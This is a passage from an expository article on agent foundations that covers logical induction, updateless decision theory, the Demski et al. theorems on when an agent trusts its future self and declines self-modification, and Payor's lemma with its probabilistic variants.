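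The agent comes to trust other consistent theories in the same way, including ones stronger than T. An inductor given PA's theorems learns to trust ZFC up to any such limit, if ZFC is consistent. This alone would be easy to achieve, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, because a program could call every theory consistent until somebody found a contradiction. But for any list of inconsistent theories that an efficient program can generate, the inductor also learns to distrust them promptly, even when the shortest contradictions are enormously long.

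It never becomes certain of Con(T), the claim without a limit. Suppose the price of Con(T) sank towards zero. A trader with one dollar could buy a share for 50 cents when the price fell below 50 cents, another for 25 cents when it fell below 25, and so on, never risking more than the dollar. T, if sound, never refutes Con(T), so all those shares might still pay out, and the possible profit would have no limit. The price therefore stays above some positive amount. A trader who does the same with ¬Con(T) keeps the price of Con(T) below a dollar.

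The agent should sell the bookmaker's original ticket, which has no deadline, only if the price of Con(T) settles above 99 cents, and the theorems don't guarantee that it will. The price may settle lower even though the agent expects every particular search to fail, because the prover never lists anything that counts against nonstandard "proofs", so the agent keeps giving them some probability.

### From trusted beliefs to trusted successors

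A theorem about successors did not follow quickly, although the argument for one seems simple. The agent trusts its later beliefs and the successor acts on those beliefs, so the agent should approve of the successor.

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences, but Garrabrant and colleagues say that it isn't a decision-making algorithm. It can't even direct its computation towards the sentences that matter for a choice. Turning it into an agent requires a rule for judging actions it won't take. Its probabilities conditional on such an action may be unreasonable because T proves that the action isn't taken, and the refusal to cross the troll's bridge has the same cause.

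Demski and colleagues wanted to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. This should make it stable, since it has no reason to restrict its future choices later. But the first probabilities a logical inductor assigns are nearly arbitrary, and one wouldn't want an agent to base all its decisions on them.

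UDT also has a problem of size, because it compares everything the agent might observe. For an agent that learns by thinking, an observation includes its whole state of belief, and a sentence describing all its current probabilities is far longer than any sentence it has yet assigned a probability. Earlier work by Martín Soto and Demski added conditions that made a version of UDT possible, but by Demski's own account that version was not very good, and the work produced no theorem about successors.

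### Understanding Trust

*Understanding Trust* initially leaves logical induction aside and examines what an ordinary maximiser of expected payoff would need in order to trust. One decision-maker trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The two may be the same agent at different times. The authors hope eventually to cover people who rely on AI systems, and AI systems that let people correct them. A policy says what the agent does after each possible observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which fix in advance what the agent will do after some other observation.

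The easiest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once. If payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, then for every policy with self-modifications, an equally good policy without them produces the same behaviour, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and so has no later decision to trust.

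UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, and this can go wrong. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of doing so, and then chooses again, knowing that it is the second time. It gets ten dollars for pressing green twice, five for pressing red twice, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks it probably presses red the other time, it presses red. To rule this out, the second theorem assumes that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy is also at least as good as the agent's own action. The paper calls this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it amounts to the agent believing that its decisions are good.

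In the third theorem, the agent reasons about how it will decide. Each self-modification may change only one response and can't force further modifications. Suppose the agent at the warehouse could rewire itself now to leave box 7 shut when it gets there.

1. Rewiring is worth exactly as much as going through the motions without rewiring, given that the agent will leave box 7 shut anyway. (The assumption is that the world doesn't reward or punish rewiring as such.)
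2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an action now and an action at box 7.
3. The agent expects at least as much as this if, at box 7, it will take *whichever action belongs to the best combination*, even if it doesn't know which action that is. (Assumption.)
4. The agent is certain that this action is also the one that will look best at box 7 taken by itself. (Assumption.)
5. The agent is certain that at box 7 it will do whatever looks best. (Assumption.) So the condition in line 3 adds nothing to what it already expects.
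6. Rewiring is therefore worth no more than the best thing it can do now without rewiring.

The agent never has to predict what it will do at box 7, which is what Fallenstein and Soares asked of such reasoning. It also never needs □P→P.

Line 3 serves much of the purpose that □P→P did before, though. Demski and colleagues concede that it is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent need not know what it will choose, but it must not underestimate what the choice is worth. They also point out that the proof nests expectations inside expectations, so the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. The 2013 framework could supply them, but not in a way that a computer could carry out.

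The limits on self-modification are also severe. The authors think they can loosen these limits considerably but not remove them, because an agent that learns from experience never sees all the results of a permanent change. An agent that doesn't *strictly prefer* to rewire itself may still do so when the payoffs are equal.

Demski and colleagues call all three results mathematical sketches. For a more realistic theorem, they plan to return to logical induction, using a variant by Sam Eisenstat that is meant to deal with the problem of size. They conjecture that some further conditions on the agent's beliefs would then be enough.

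### Payor's lemma

Agents also lose something when Löb's theorem fails. Two FairBots cooperate because bounded Löb gives them a proof that they will. With probabilities in place of proofs, there is no such theorem to appeal to. Payor's lemma may fill the gap:

If T ⊢ □(□φ→φ) → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Andrew Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads φ as "everyone in the group cooperates". The formula □φ→φ then means that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will cooperate. The lemma assumes that the group will cooperate once it has verified this conditional about itself, and concludes that the group cooperates. When □ again means provability, the lemma's proof is much shorter than the proof of Löb's theorem.

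1. T ⊢ φ → (□φ→φ). (Logic alone.)
2. T ⊢ □φ → □(□φ→φ). (D1 and D2, from line 1.)
3. T ⊢ □(□φ→φ) → φ. (The supposition.)
4. T ⊢ □φ → φ. (Lines 2 and 3.)
5. T ⊢ □(□φ→φ). (D1, from line 4.)
6. T ⊢ φ. (Lines 3 and 5.)

There is no self-referential sentence here, and no use of D3, the condition that failed in the probabilistic version of Löb's proof.

The lemma adds nothing to Löb's theorem when □ means provability, since □(□φ→φ) and □φ are then equivalent by Löb's theorem. The two formulas are no longer equivalent when □φ means "φ has a probability above 90%". As Demski notes in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, someone can be quite sure that their opinion of φ is accurate and still think φ unlikely.

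Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* goes through the proof with this new meaning. D2 no longer holds, because an agent that is 91 per cent sure of "if φ, then ψ" and 91 per cent sure of φ may be only 82 per cent sure of ψ. But line 2 needs less, because T *proves* the conditional in line 1. This makes □φ→φ at least as probable as φ, so if φ is above 90 per cent, □φ→φ is too. Line 5 holds because the agent gives probability 1 to what T proves. The other lines are ordinary logic.

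The contradiction 0=1 shows why Payor's lemma still holds when high probability replaces provability, and Löb's theorem doesn't. T can prove "if Pr(0=1) > 90%, then 0=1", because it proves that Pr(0=1) is 0. Löb's theorem would turn this into a proof of 0=1. To get 0=1 from Payor's lemma, T would have to prove "if it is more than 90% likely that (if Pr(0=1) > 90%, then 0=1), then 0=1". T proves that the statement in parentheses is more than 90% likely, so if it also proved the whole sentence, it would prove 0=1, which a consistent T can't do.

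Demski was unsure whether the two rules the proof uses are consistent with the usual laws of probability. The two rules alone are consistent, but only because giving every sentence probability 1 satisfies them. Yudhister Kumar, in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, argued that the lemma holds in the 2013 logic, which is known to be consistent. Demski objected that the argument treats probability 1 as equivalent to provability. The sentence "Pr(L) is less than 1" is a counterexample, since it has probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. According to the LessWrong page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, a probabilistic version is only a possibility.

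It would be worth having, because cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile. Two agents that consider each other's theories almost certainly sound may still fail to cooperate if one theory proves slightly more than the other. But Payor's lemma, like bounded Löb, helps only with things the agents themselves bring about, so it does not help in the warehouse case. Even for cooperation, Critch's rule fits one known game in which "cooperate" already has a meaning. In November 2025 Demski tried to turn the lemma into a general procedure for choosing actions, but did not find one that works with probabilities.
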